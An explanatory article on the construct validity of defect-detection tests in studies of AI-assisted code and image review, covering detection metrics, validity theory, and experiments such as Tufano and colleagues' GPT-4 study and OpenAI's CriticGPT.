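# Construct validity of defect-detection tests in studies of AI-assisted review

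## What is a defect-detection test, and what would make it valid?

In a defect-detection test, reviewers examine material with known defects, such as computer code, medical scans or documents, and researchers score them on how many of the defects they report. Researchers often use these tests to study AI-assisted review, in which a person judges material while seeing comments, marks or scores from an AI. In code review, for instance, a programmer reads a colleague's proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the shared program or block it. An AI may also comment on the change.

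Defect-detection tests exist because people rarely know how many defects everyday material contains. A software team can count the bugs that its reviewers stopped and some of the escaped defects, which passed review and surfaced later, but other defects never surface. The catch rate, the share of all real defects that review stops in everyday work, therefore usually has no known denominator. Researchers instead test review on material with known defects. They either add the defects themselves (planted defects) or recover real ones from past records, such as bugs that developers later fixed (mined defects). Tests are also useful for medical scans because a trial in real clinics may be impractical where a disease is rare, since it would need too many patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notes this problem in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance for makers of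 software that marks suspicious spots on medical images. A collection of past scans with extra diseased cases is a possible substitute.

Suppose two groups of programmers review the same program. It has 100 functions (self-contained blocks of code), and researchers have planted one bug in each of ten of them. One group works unaided and the other sees comments from an AI. The typical unaided reviewer reports five of the ten bugs, the typical assisted reviewer reports seven, and the researchers conclude that "AI improves review". The counts are hard to dispute, but the conclusion is an interpretation of them that depends on many assumptions.

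### Hits, misses, false alarms and correct passes

A reviewer's judgement of a function has four possible outcomes. If the function has a bug, the reviewer either reports it (a hit) or does not (a miss). If the function has no bug, the reviewer either reports one anyway (a false alarm) or passes the function (a correct pass). The invented figures below complete the example.

| | Unaided reviewer | Reviewer with AI comments |
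|---|---|---|
| Hits | 5 | 7 |
| Misses | 5 | 3 |
| False alarms | 9 | 18 |
| Correct passes | 81 | 72 |
| Detection rate, or sensitivity (hits ÷ defective functions) | 50% | 70% |
| Specificity (correct passes ÷ sound functions) | 90% | 80% |
| Precision (hits ÷ all reports) | 36% | 28% |
| Correct judgements overall | 86% | 79% |

The detection rate is the share of a test's known defects that a reviewer reports. Where each item holds at most one defect, it equals what medical researchers call sensitivity. Researchers who recorded only hits would see this rate rise by 20 percentage points but would miss that false alarms doubled and that the assisted reviewer judged fewer functions correctly overall. Some of the rise could come from a lower response criterion (how much evidence a reviewer demands before reporting a defect), without the reviewer getting any better at telling defective code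 from correct code.

The assisted reviewer stopped two more bugs and raised nine more false alarms. Leaving reading time aside, review improved only if a missed bug does more than four and a half times as much harm as a false alarm. That may well be true for a payment system, but it probably isn't for a throwaway script.

The FDA recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity as a pair, both based on an explicit decision by the reader, such as whether to recall the patient. It also recommends a measure based on the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against one minus specificity at each threshold for a positive answer. Precision needs more care because it also depends on prevalence, the share of reviewed items that contain a defect. A precision of 28 percent in a test where one function in ten is defective does not apply to work where one in a hundred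 is.

The fourth row of the table is hard to apply to real code, which does not come with one bug per function. When a file may hold several bugs anywhere, there is no natural way to count the places where a reviewer correctly flagged nothing. Radiologists have the same difficulty with scans that show several lesions. For this case, the FDA's guidance describes a variant of the ROC curve that plots sensitivity against the number of false marks per set of images. The counterpart in code review would be the number of false alarms per proposed change.

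A test also needs a rule for what counts as a hit. For scans, the rule may require the reader's mark to overlap the true lesion, or the mark's centre to fall inside it, and the FDA wants the rule fixed before the study starts. In code review, a reviewer may comment on the right line but give the wrong reason. A lenient rule counts that comment as a hit, while a strict one can count it as both a miss and a false alarm, so the choice of rule alone can change every reported percentage.

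### The AI alone, the person alone, and the person with the AI

"AI improves review" also leaves it unclear whose performance the score describes. Suppose the AI's comments alone point to eight of the ten bugs. Eight is then the score of the AI reviewer, an AI that reviews alone. The unaided person finds five bugs, including four of the AI's eight, so between them they could find nine. Yet the assisted reviewer in the table reported seven. A reviewer could reach seven by keeping their own five finds and accepting only two of the four AI comments that point to bugs they had missed. A more trusting reviewer might accept every AI comment, stop reading the code without comments, and finish with eight. Researchers have to measure the assisted score because the scores of eight and five do not determine it.

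Medical device regulators already separate these measurements. The FDA's companion guidance, *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data*, has separate headings for clinical assessment, in which readers use the software, and standalone assessment, which tests the software by itself. The guidance on clinical assessment gives reasons why standalone assessment cannot replace it. Readers' performance with the software may depend on when the marks appear, what they look like, how many there are, and what the reader knows about the abnormalities the software is designed to mark.

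The experiment also depends on when clinicians see the software's marks. If they are meant to consult the software only after forming their own view, the FDA describes a sequential design in which the clinician interprets the scan alone and then again with the marks, possibly in one sitting. If the marks are available throughout, the clinician interprets the same scans in two sessions, and the FDA recommends at least four weeks between them so that memory does not help. An AI that comments on a code change before the human reviewer opens it resembles the second case. Studies usually compare a clinician using the software with a clinician working alone. For software meant as a second reader, the FDA also accepts a comparison with two clinicians reading the same scan. This is a harder test, because an AI might improve on a lone reviewer's results and still help less than a second reviewer would.

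Scores for the AI alone are plentiful because benchmarks (fixed sets of problems with an answer key) make them easy to produce. But benchmarks are often weakly grounded even as measures of the AI alone. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, cite a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks for large language models. More than half had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition, and slightly under half had no reported argument or evidence that they measured it. Even a better-grounded benchmark would measure only the AI.

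The opposite mistake is to treat a score achieved with a tool as evidence that the person has become a better reviewer. Finding seven of ten defects with the tool does not show that the person would do better than before with it switched off. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of standards for experiments that give some participants access to an AI, treats this as a matter of construct validity and states that when that validity is weak, higher scores with AI do not support the claim that human capability has improved.

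### What construct validity means

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the property it is said to measure. The term comes from a committee of the American Psychological Association that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what test makers should establish before they publish a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), explained the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, which later writers still start from. They defined a construct as an attribute that researchers postulate in people and expect test performance to reflect. They held that construct validity needs investigating whenever no outside measure and no agreed body of content fully defines the quality of interest. This applies to review, because there is no agreed list of everything a reviewer ought to find and the catch rate usually cannot be measured.

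Their main example separates a result from its interpretation. Suppose that a test score correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when somebody tells them they have failed a psychology exam. Reporting this correlation requires only the coefficient and the conditions of the study. Once a researcher claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, rival explanations matter. Perhaps it measures academic ambition, in which case a threat to the students' money should produce a different result. The researcher then looks for findings that the rival explanations predict differently. In a study of AI-assisted review, the result might be that assisted reviewers reported seven bugs and unaided reviewers five. "AI improves review" is an interpretation of that result, like the claim about anxiety.

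Some of the evidence that Cronbach and Meehl recommended is easy to apply to defect-detection tests. Researchers can compare groups that ought to differ, and experienced reviewers should outscore beginners. Researchers can also watch people take the test. If pupils make errors on a mathematics test because they misread the questions, a low score reflects their reading instead of their mathematical competence. Similarly, if assisted reviewers copy the AI's comments without opening the code, seven hits are weak evidence of their judgement. No single result establishes validity, and Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to state a degree of validity rather than declare a test valid.

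Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of the meaning of scores, not of the test itself, because scores also depend on who takes the test and in what context. The ten-bug test can therefore be judged valid or invalid only for a specific claim. It might support the claim that programmers like these, with this tool, report more bugs of these kinds. The claim that fewer faults will reach customers would need much more evidence.

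*Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) applies construct validity to the causes in an experiment as well as to the outcomes. In the example, "AI" refers to one version of one model, showing comments in one layout. The comments also gave reviewers a list of places to look, and a list from a colleague or from a program that checks code against fixed rules might have had the same effect. If so, the effect is real but should not be attributed to AI specifically.

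Messick counted the social consequences of using a test as part of its validity. Shadish and colleagues objected that validity concerns the truth of inferences, and that actions and consequences, which cannot be true or false, should be evaluated separately. The narrower usage is easier to work with in studies of review because it separates whether assisted reviewers catch more defects from whether the extra catches are worth the resources they require. Under this usage, an inference about consequences, such as "Teams that use this tool make better merge decisions", still needs evidence like any other.

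### Too little of the property, or something else mixed in

Messick named two main threats to construct validity and thought both were present in every assessment. The first, construct underrepresentation, occurs when a test leaves out important parts of the property it is meant to measure. Suppose that all ten planted bugs are slips visible within a single line, such as a loop that runs one step too far. Reviewers at work should also notice when a change is based on a misunderstanding of the requirement, or when two files that look fine separately fail together, but this test doesn't measure whether they do. The omission matters most when the bugs that remain are the kind the tool is best at finding. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns of outcomes that cover only the part of performance that the model makes easier. Such a test overstates the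 benefit for review as a whole, however carefully the researchers run it.

The second threat is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores change for reasons unrelated to the property being measured. Suppose graders read each reviewer's comments and decide whether they identify the planted bug. Assisted reviewers submit smoother prose because an AI drafted it, and the graders give credit to comments that are fluent but vague. The assisted group's score then rises even though its members did not find the bug more often. The same guidelines mention fluency and verbosity as ways an AI can raise scores like this.

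Messick divided irrelevant variance into difficulty and easiness. An unfamiliar programming language makes a test irrelevantly difficult for some reviewers, while a clue in the material or earlier acquaintance with it makes the test irrelevantly easy. When a study compares two groups, it matters most whether such factors affect both equally. A confusing display that makes every reviewer miss one bug lowers both groups' scores but leaves the reported difference unchanged. Generous marking of fluent comments changes that difference if one group's comments are more fluent.

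Whether a skill is irrelevant to a test depends on the property the researchers want to measure. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is arguably irrelevant to mathematical knowledge but is part of a broader notion of mathematical power. Similarly, clear writing contaminates the score if the property is spotting bugs, but is part of the property if researchers mean review in the full sense, which includes getting the author to understand and fix the problem. If researchers don't say which they mean, readers can't tell whether the score is contaminated.

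### Agreement with work and resemblance to work

Criterion validity is the degree to which a score agrees with or predicts an outside measure, here performance at work. Cronbach and Meehl distinguished predictive validity, where researchers obtain the outside measure some time after the test, from concurrent validity, where they obtain both at about the same time. A software company could check predictive validity by giving its reviewers the ten-bug test in January and comparing their scores with the number of bugs they missed at work over the following year.

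Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that a criterion, the outside measure used to check a test, is sometimes no more valid than the test itself. A log of escaped bugs omits those that never surfaced, and it may show more misses for reviewers of heavily used code, where users run into more of the faults. A weak correlation between the test and the log could therefore come from flaws in either. Breast screening offers a better chance to check a test's validity, since researchers have measured the same readers both on test sets and at work.

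A study of AI assistance needs to show that when the AI improves test scores, it also improves performance at work. Even a strong correlation between the two does not establish this. Cronbach and Meehl discuss the parallel case of coaching. A rise in pupils' scores counts in the test's favour if coaching also improves their intellectual functioning in school, but if it improves only their test taking, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Similarly, a defect-detection test could rank unaided reviewers well and still exaggerate how much AI comments help them at work.

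Ecological validity is the degree to which a study's material, people, incentives and setting match those of the work it is about. A study in which students spend an hour looking for planted bugs in an unfamiliar program, with no stake in the result, has low ecological validity. Messick refers to a related idea from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, ecological sampling, which means choosing tasks by their functional importance in the real activity. By that standard, the mix of bugs matters as well as the realism of each one.

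A test can predict performance without resembling the work. In an example of Cronbach and Meehl's, an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something he does care about. Resemblance also does not guarantee prediction. Messick warned that irrelevant variance is a particular concern in realistic simulations, because a rich context contains clues that people can use. A test built from a real project and its real history may resemble work and still reward reviewers for recognising which changes somebody has tampered with.

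### From a score to an outcome

Cronbach and Meehl required a chain of inference, possibly probabilistic, between a test and the construct it is said to measure. For AI-assisted review, the full chain runs from the test score to the ability to find the kind of defect tested, then to the catch rate at work, decision quality and finally outcomes.

1. From the score to ability on such defects. The difference between the groups must come from better detection with the AI, and not from generous scoring, clues in the material or a greater readiness to report.
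2. From ability on such defects to the catch rate at work. The test defects must stand for the real ones, and reviewers must behave in roughly the same way when defects are rare, deadlines press and nobody is keeping score. The FDA warns that adding extra diseased cases to a test will likely alter how readers perform.
3. From the catch rate to decision quality, meaning how good the resulting choices are once misses, false alarms and time all count. A team can catch more bugs and still decide worse if it blocks many sound changes.
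4. From decision quality to outcomes, such as fewer failures for users or fewer deaths from cancer. Some caught defects would never have harmed anyone.

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that each step from data to claim and from claim to decision needs its own justification. One of their examples is software that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. In a study of past images, the software had high sensitivity and specificity when compared with ophthalmologists' judgements. Because the disease has visible signs in the retina, they accept this as support for the claim that the software detects it. The claim that it can guide referral or treatment in a particular clinic, they say, needs further validation. This example concerns software judged by itself, so a study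 of assisted people has one more thing to establish.

A single weak link can cut the gain by more than half. Suppose the 20-point gain in the example is genuine, but bugs of the planted kinds make up only 40 percent of the defects in real changes, and the AI does not change how often reviewers catch the rest. The overall catch rate then rises by 8 points, even if reviewers work exactly as they did in the test.

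Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes a general rule of this sort for tests of AI agents, in which losses multiply from stage to stage. A procedure that keeps 70 percent of the valid signal at the first stage, 80 percent at the second and 75 percent at the third would keep at most 42 percent overall. Caban presents the rule as a heuristic bound, not a theorem, and the percentages are hard to determine because validity has no natural unit. The rule may also be too optimistic for review, because multiplying positive fractions can shrink a benefit but never reverse it. A tool that raises the catch rate can still make decisions worse if its false alarms do enough harm.

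## What have controlled experiments on AI-assisted review measured?

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024) reports an experiment much like the ten-bug example. Professional developers reviewed small programs with planted defects, and some reviews started from comments by GPT-4, the model ChatGPT Plus used at the time. With those comments, developers reported more issues overall but no larger share of the planted defects.

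### Forty-eight planted defects in twelve small programs

The study used six programs, including a tic-tac-toe game and a converter between number formats. Each had a Java and a Python version, and lengths ranged from 75 to 528 lines. The researchers planted 48 defects, between one and seven per program, and modelled the mix on an earlier catalogue of what reviewers find in practice. As in that catalogue, most were problems that made the code harder to maintain, such as duplicated code or documentation that contradicted the program. Going by their percentages, there were about 34 of these and about 14 functional faults. One defect made the number converter use base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

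The researchers invited 82 developers, and 32 completed at least one review. They analysed 72 reviews by 29 people, 24 per condition, so that every condition had the same programs. These 29 participants had a median of ten years' programming experience. The researchers had asked each of them for three reviews, one per condition, each on a different program.

In one condition, the developer had no AI comments. In another, the developer received a review that GPT-4 had written in response to a one-sentence request, and could keep, edit or delete its comments and add new ones. To imitate a perfect tool in the third condition, the researchers wrote a review that named every planted defect and nothing else, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told participants that it had been generated automatically.

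| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted defects reported, median | 50% | 50% | about 100% |
| Issues in the supplied review, mean | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that developers kept, mean | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| All issues reported, mean | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Total time in minutes, mean (median) | 42 (37) | 56 (42) | 57 (50) |
| Confidence from 1 to 5, mean | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
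| Distinct lines with a comment, whole group | 484 | 371 | 407 |

GPT-4's reviews identified 42 percent of the planted defects on average, so the developers who started from them did only slightly better than the AI alone and no better than unaided developers. With 24 reviews per condition, there were too few for the equal medians to establish that the comments had no effect. The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant, and the researchers discarded 13 of the 72 timings as measurement errors. Still, the averages are no evidence that AI comments save time. Even with the complete review, developers had to read each comment, understand it and check it against the code.

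The clearest difference was in the total number of issues reported, which was 11.8 with GPT-4's review and 7.7 without it. The researchers asked two outside developers to rate the issues' severity from 1 (no need to fix it before approving the code) to 3 (a showstopper). Planted defects averaged 2.2. Other issues that unaided developers found averaged 1.8, and those from GPT-4's reviews averaged 1.6. Both raters gave a low score to a comment that a method's logic was sound, with a suggestion to add comments explaining it. Tufano and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's reviews led developers to report more low-severity issues but not more high-severity ones.

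The ratings support this conclusion only modestly. The two raters had a weighted kappa of 0.315, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, although they gave opposite extreme ratings to just 5 percent of the issues. Moreover, the median rating was 2 for both GPT-4's additional issues and the planted defects. Many of GPT-4's additional issues may have been worth reporting, but a detection rate based only on planted defects gives no credit for them.

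The researchers did not count false alarms, and their severity scale had no value for an incorrect comment. They write that developers considered most of GPT-4's issues valid, meaning that developers kept them in the final review. Developers kept an average of 7.1 of 8.8 issues, or 81 percent. (The researchers' own summary gives 89 percent, perhaps because they averaged the percentages of individual reviews.) Some of the kept comments may have been wrong, so the results can't be sorted into hits, misses, false alarms and correct passes.

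### Detecting a defect and accepting a comment

The detection rate in this experiment combines two different acts. If the AI's review does not mention a planted defect, the developer has to find it. If the review does mention it, the developer only has to leave the comment in place, and the researchers then score the defect as found. Let *c* be the share of planted defects that the AI's comments name, *a* the share of those comments that the developer keeps, and *d* the share of the remaining defects that the developer finds. The detection rate *D* is then

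*D* = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*d*

Without an AI review, *c* is zero and *D* equals *d*, so the score measures how well people find defects. With the complete review, *c* is one and *D* equals *a*, so the score measures only how often people keep correct comments. Both scores are called detection rates, although they measure different tasks.

With GPT-4's review, the score combines comments that developers accepted with defects they found themselves. *c* was about 0.42 and *D* about 0.50, but the researchers do not report *a* separately for comments on planted defects. If developers kept all of these comments, they found only about 14 percent of the defects that GPT-4 had missed. If they kept 81 percent, as they did for GPT-4's issues in general, they found about 28 percent of those defects. These figures are rough because *D* is a median and *c* is a mean. On either assumption, accepted comments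 account for at least two thirds of the score, so a detection rate of 50 percent with GPT-4's review is evidence of a different skill from the same rate without it.

The near-perfect score with the complete review is ambiguous in another way. Every comment in that review was correct, so a developer who checked each one against the code would score 100 percent, and so would a developer who trusted the tool completely and checked nothing. Some signs suggest that participants did check. On average, they spent 57 minutes on the task, 17 of them reading and writing comments, and reported 5.6 further issues of their own. But a person can read code carefully and still defer to the tool whenever it makes a claim, so these signs don't establish whether participants checked the tool's comments.

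To separate sound judgement from acquiescence, researchers would need a condition in which the review mixes correct comments with plausible wrong ones, written in the same style and attributed to the same source. If a review contained four of each, a developer who accepts everything would keep all eight, while one with good judgement would keep the four correct comments and delete most of the others. The researchers would report both the share of correct comments kept and the share of wrong comments kept, just as sensitivity is reported with specificity. GPT-4's reviews probably contained some wrong comments, but the researchers did not establish which ones, so it is unknown whether developers were right to drop the 1.7 issues they removed from the average review.

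Researchers already know how to make suitable wrong comments. *CRJudgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for AIs that judge review comments, includes wrong comments created by negating a correct one, substituting a symbol, or attaching the comment to a different place in the code. Human experts then verified that each altered comment was wrong in its new context. An experiment with human reviewers would also need a realistic proportion of wrong comments. If half the comments were wrong, developers might quickly learn to distrust a tool they would have trusted at work.

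*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 385 participants reviewed a code change and decided whether to accept a proposed revision to it. Some revisions were correct and others were incorrect. The researchers also varied how complex the code was and whether the revision was labeled as coming from a human or an AI. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect.

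Tufano and colleagues deliberately chose programs that any seasoned developer could easily understand, such as a tic-tac-toe game. Given the effect of complexity, developers may accept more wrong comments in an unfamiliar production system. In the experiment with 385 participants, "AI" was only a label, and the researchers did not vary whether participants received a suggestion. The experiment therefore measured how people judge a suggestion they are given, but not whether having one makes them miss defects elsewhere.

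In an experiment on writing code, Serafini and colleagues used only wrong advice. According to the summary in *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), they manipulated ChatGPT to recommend MD5, an insecure method of scrambling data, to 76 participants. Neither warnings nor interventions in the prompts overcame participants' over-reliance on its advice. This is strong evidence that people accept bad advice from an AI. But an experiment with only bad advice, like one with only good advice, cannot identify good judges. In this experiment, a participant who rejected everything would look as competent as one who could tell good advice from bad.

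### Did the AI's comments narrow the search?

Developers given GPT-4's review could in principle have found more defects than either GPT-4 or unaided developers. If they had kept all its correct comments and searched the code as well as unaided developers did, their detection rate would have been between 50 and 92 percent. The low end assumes that people find everything GPT-4 finds, and the high end assumes that the two never find the same defect. If the two find defects independently, the rate would have been 71 percent. The observed median was at the bottom of the range.

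Tufano and colleagues think that seeing the AI's review first biased developers towards the places it mentioned, so that they found barely any of the defects it had missed. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of an initial piece of information to pull later judgements towards it. In code review, a developer may check the places the AI listed thoroughly and read the rest of the program less carefully, either because the list feels complete or because checking it has used up their patience.

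A rival explanation doesn't involve any change in how people search. GPT-4 and human reviewers may find the same easy defects and miss the same hard ones, in which case 50 percent is what they can reach together. But the overlap would have to be very large. If developers with GPT-4's review kept all its correct comments, they found about 14 percent of the defects it missed. Unaided developers who did equally badly on those defects would have to find practically every defect GPT-4 named to reach 50 percent overall. If developers with the review kept only 81 percent of the correct comments, the requirement falls to about 80 percent of the defects GPT-4 named, which is less far-fetched.

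Evidence from real projects suggests that the overlap between human and AI reviews is usually small. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compares 447 comments by human reviewers with ChatGPT's reviews of the same code changes. ChatGPT raised only 10 percent of the points that the human reviewers raised. The material in that study was quite different from the experiment's, though, so a direct check would use the experiment's own defects. Tufano and colleagues' published detection rates combine the defects GPT-4 named with those it missed. An informative comparison would use only the missed defects and test whether unaided developers found more of them than developers who had seen GPT-4's review.

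The total number of issues reported is a reason to doubt that AI comments reduce searching in general. Unaided developers reported 7.7 issues on average. If about two of these were planted defects (half of an average of four), they found about 5.7 others. Developers given the complete review reported 9.6 issues, including the four planted defects, so they found 5.6 others. On this rough calculation, developers given four correct comments reported about as many issues of their own as unaided developers did. Developers given GPT-4's longer review added fewer issues (4.7) to the ones they kept, but GPT-4 had probably already mentioned some that they would otherwise have written themselves.

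Tufano and colleagues base their case for anchoring partly on which lines of code received comments. Across the 24 reviews in each condition, unaided developers commented on 484 distinct lines, and developers with GPT-4's review commented on 371. In the Java number converter, three unaided reviewers raised eight issues at places that only one of them commented on, compared with three such issues among three reviewers with GPT-4's review.

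These counts show that reviewers who start from the same AI review produce more similar reviews, but not that each person examined less code. Everyone who reviewed a given program with GPT-4's help received the same comments, and a line counts only once however many people comment on it. If two unaided reviewers each comment on ten different lines, they cover 20 distinct lines. If both instead keep the same five AI comments and each comments on five other lines of their own, they cover only 15, although each still comments on ten. In the experiment, the number of lines that an individual review covered also did not clearly differ between conditions. Nor did GPT-4's comments only reduce the set of lines that people would have commented on anyway, since 181 of the 371 lines received no comment in either of the other conditions.

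A developer may also have left no comment on a line because they read it closely and found it to be fine. Tufano and colleagues' software logged actions such as opening and editing files, which does not show where in a file somebody looked. Eye tracking could show this, including whether reviewers skim code that an AI has not commented on. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) describes an eye-tracking experiment on code review with planted faults, but the researchers varied whether code was labelled as AI-written and did not give reviewers AI comments.

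Similarity between reviews matters for teams. If two colleagues review the same change starting from the same AI review, the second colleague adds less than an independent reviewer would. An experiment that scores reviewers one at a time cannot measure this loss.

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the reviewer has inspected the code, as in the sequential design that the FDA describes for medical scans, but they did not test this. Adding it as a fourth condition would be a good test of anchoring, because only the timing of the comments would change. Developers may not like the delay, however. In a field experiment at the company WirelessCar, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, compared AI reviews that appeared upfront with AI help on demand, and developers generally preferred the upfront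 reviews.

Comments that direct attention can also be useful. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 participants reviewed code with or without seeing existing review comments. The comments helped reviewers find specific types of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked. An AI's comments therefore help overall only if the defects they help reviewers notice outweigh those they distract reviewers from, which will depend on which defects the AI names.

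### CriticGPT, an earlier study at OpenAI

OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on paid contractors' ratings of its answers, and its researchers expected contractors to overlook more errors as the models improved. The researchers therefore trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to critique code that ChatGPT had produced. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared critiques by CriticGPT alone, by contractors alone, and by contractors with CriticGPT's help. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and took about 50 minutes per critique.

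Assisted contractors received a form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. Here too, they mostly kept a comment unchanged or removed it, and less often reworded one or added their own.

Other contractors, who did not know who had written what, saw four critiques of the same code side by side. They rated each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it mentioned the known bug, whether it missed any severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or an invented bug, and how good it was overall. The researchers then calculated how often one source received a higher rating than another, which is a preference rate rather than a detection rate. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), which discusses tools for auditing scientific code, accordingly describes CriticGPT's reported result as a preference or a comparison between critiques. On bugs that had occurred naturally,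 raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of unaided contractors in 63 percent of comparisons, and preferred assisted contractors' critiques to those of unaided contractors in 60 percent.

Unlike Tufano and colleagues, McAleese and colleagues measured false alarms. Contractors who used CriticGPT wrote much more comprehensive critiques than unaided contractors, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. Their critiques included fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, though more than those of unaided contractors. This is the pattern we would expect if people mostly removed bad comments and seldom added good ones. It is also some evidence that contractors judged the comments, which a study with only correct comments cannot provide.

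McAleese and colleagues used two collections of bugs and compared them. For the first, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one. The researchers asked the contractors to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, but did not strictly enforce this. The second contained natural errors by ChatGPT that an earlier contractor had noticed and described. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch.

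The way the bugs were selected skewed both collections. Contractors chose inserted bugs partly for being hard for an AI, which should have put CriticGPT at a disadvantage, yet both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught far more of them than the contractors did. A human had noticed every natural bug, so that collection leaves out the errors people would most need help finding. The kind of bug also affected how the models compared. CriticGPT normally generated many candidate critiques and selected one using an automatic score. Without this search step, its advantage over ChatGPT was greater on inserted bugs than on natural ones, because in training it had learned to omit types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Developers who both train and test a review tool on inserted bugs can make it look better than it would at work.

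McAleese and colleagues wanted better training ratings, and they note that finding more bugs may not lead to better ratings. In a more direct test, described in an appendix, contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to choose the correct one without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly improve their choices. The researchers suspect that the problems were too hard for the critic, since they had to generate a great many solutions to find suitable pairs. The result is still important because the benefit largely disappeared in a test that measured decisions against a known right answer.

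Another result from the study is harder to interpret. The researchers ran CriticGPT on answers, mostly not about code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24 percent of these cases said the critique had identified something that substantially lowered the rating. When second contractors re-rated answers rated flawless without seeing critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6 percent of the time. CriticGPT may have revealed real errors, but the 24 percent comes only from answers it had criticized, and there was no answer key to show how often the contractors were right to change their minds.

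### Experiments with newer models

Comparable experiments with newer models are hard to find, and researchers were still asking for them in 2026. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* lists controlled experiments on cooperation between human and AI reviewers as future work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a study of reviewers' opinions about code changes written by AI, calls for controlled and field studies of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Buyakofu, Singh and Bacchelli have recruited Java programmers for an experiment with two code reviews, in which participants may use a built-in generative AI as they see fit. This freedom is realistic, but reviewers may turn to the AI mainly when the code confuses them, so simply comparing those who used it with those who didn't could make a helpful tool look harmful.

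Several recent experiments that sound relevant tested how reviewers respond to labels on code, not how AI assistance affects their reviews. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), each participant rated four short pieces of code. Three contained two to four planted bugs, and one contained none. The page showed the author's job title and whether the author had used AI. Seniority biased the ratings, but disclosure of AI use did not. This result is about how reviewers regard AI-written code and does not show whether an AI's comments help them find bugs.

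*Helpful or Harmful?* comes closer to a test of decisions. In a controlled experiment, developers fix security vulnerabilities with the help of a language model, and the researchers check each fix by running the program's ordinary tests and trying to exploit the vulnerability again. A developer who accepts a fix because it passes the tests may still ship a vulnerable program. The task is repair, not review, but the scoring avoids one of the weaknesses of Tufano and colleagues' experiment because developers get no credit for keeping an AI's suggestion unless it works.

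The results with GPT-4 do not describe present tools. Tufano and colleagues gave their version of GPT-4 a single request to review a program. McAleese and colleagues mention that their critic could not handle several files at once or navigate a code repository. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of plausible but wrong fixes, though without a human reviewer to assist. A newer model might name far more than 42 percent of the defects that Tufano and colleagues planted.

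Both *a* and *d* describe how people behave with a particular tool, so they may change if *c* rises. Developers who learn that an AI is usually right may accept its comments more readily and search less for what it missed. With *c* at 0.8, every correct comment accepted, and *d* still at 14 percent, the detection rate would be about 83 percent, but it would be lower if developers searched less. Acceptance also depends on the setting. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that developers in open-source projects adopted 16.6 percent of the code suggestions from AI agents, whereas Tufano and colleagues' participants kept 81 percent of the issues GPT-4 reported. Keeping a comment in a review takes less commitment than changing the code, which may explain part of the gap.

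As *c* approaches one, *d* contributes less to the detection rate, and the score becomes almost entirely a measure of accepted comments. Including wrong comments would therefore be even more important in an experiment with a strong model than it was in the experiment with GPT-4. The experiment would also need enough defects that the AI misses. Otherwise there would be too few cases to estimate *d* reliably, and a reviewer who had stopped searching could still score close to 100 percent.

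## Do the defects in the test represent the defects that matter?

A detection rate is an average over the defects in the answer key, the list of known defects that researchers score a review against. Two teams testing the same reviewer can publish very different rates if one fills its key with single-line slips and the other with misunderstood requirements. Researchers usually get their defects from one of four sources, and each source favours some kinds over others.

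| Answer key | Who or what supplies the defects | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Planted by hand | A researcher who inserts them | Reflects one person's idea of a bug, and may come with clues |
| Mutants | Software that alters code by fixed rules | Small, local changes and no misunderstandings |
| Past review comments | People who reviewed the change at the time | Omits what they missed and includes matters of taste |
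| Later fixes | Developers who repaired the code | Omits bugs that nobody reported, and may blame the wrong change |

### Defects planted by hand

When researchers plant defects in a program, they know exactly where each one is, and if they write a new program for the test, no AI can have seen it in training. But the test then depends on what the researchers think a defect looks like.

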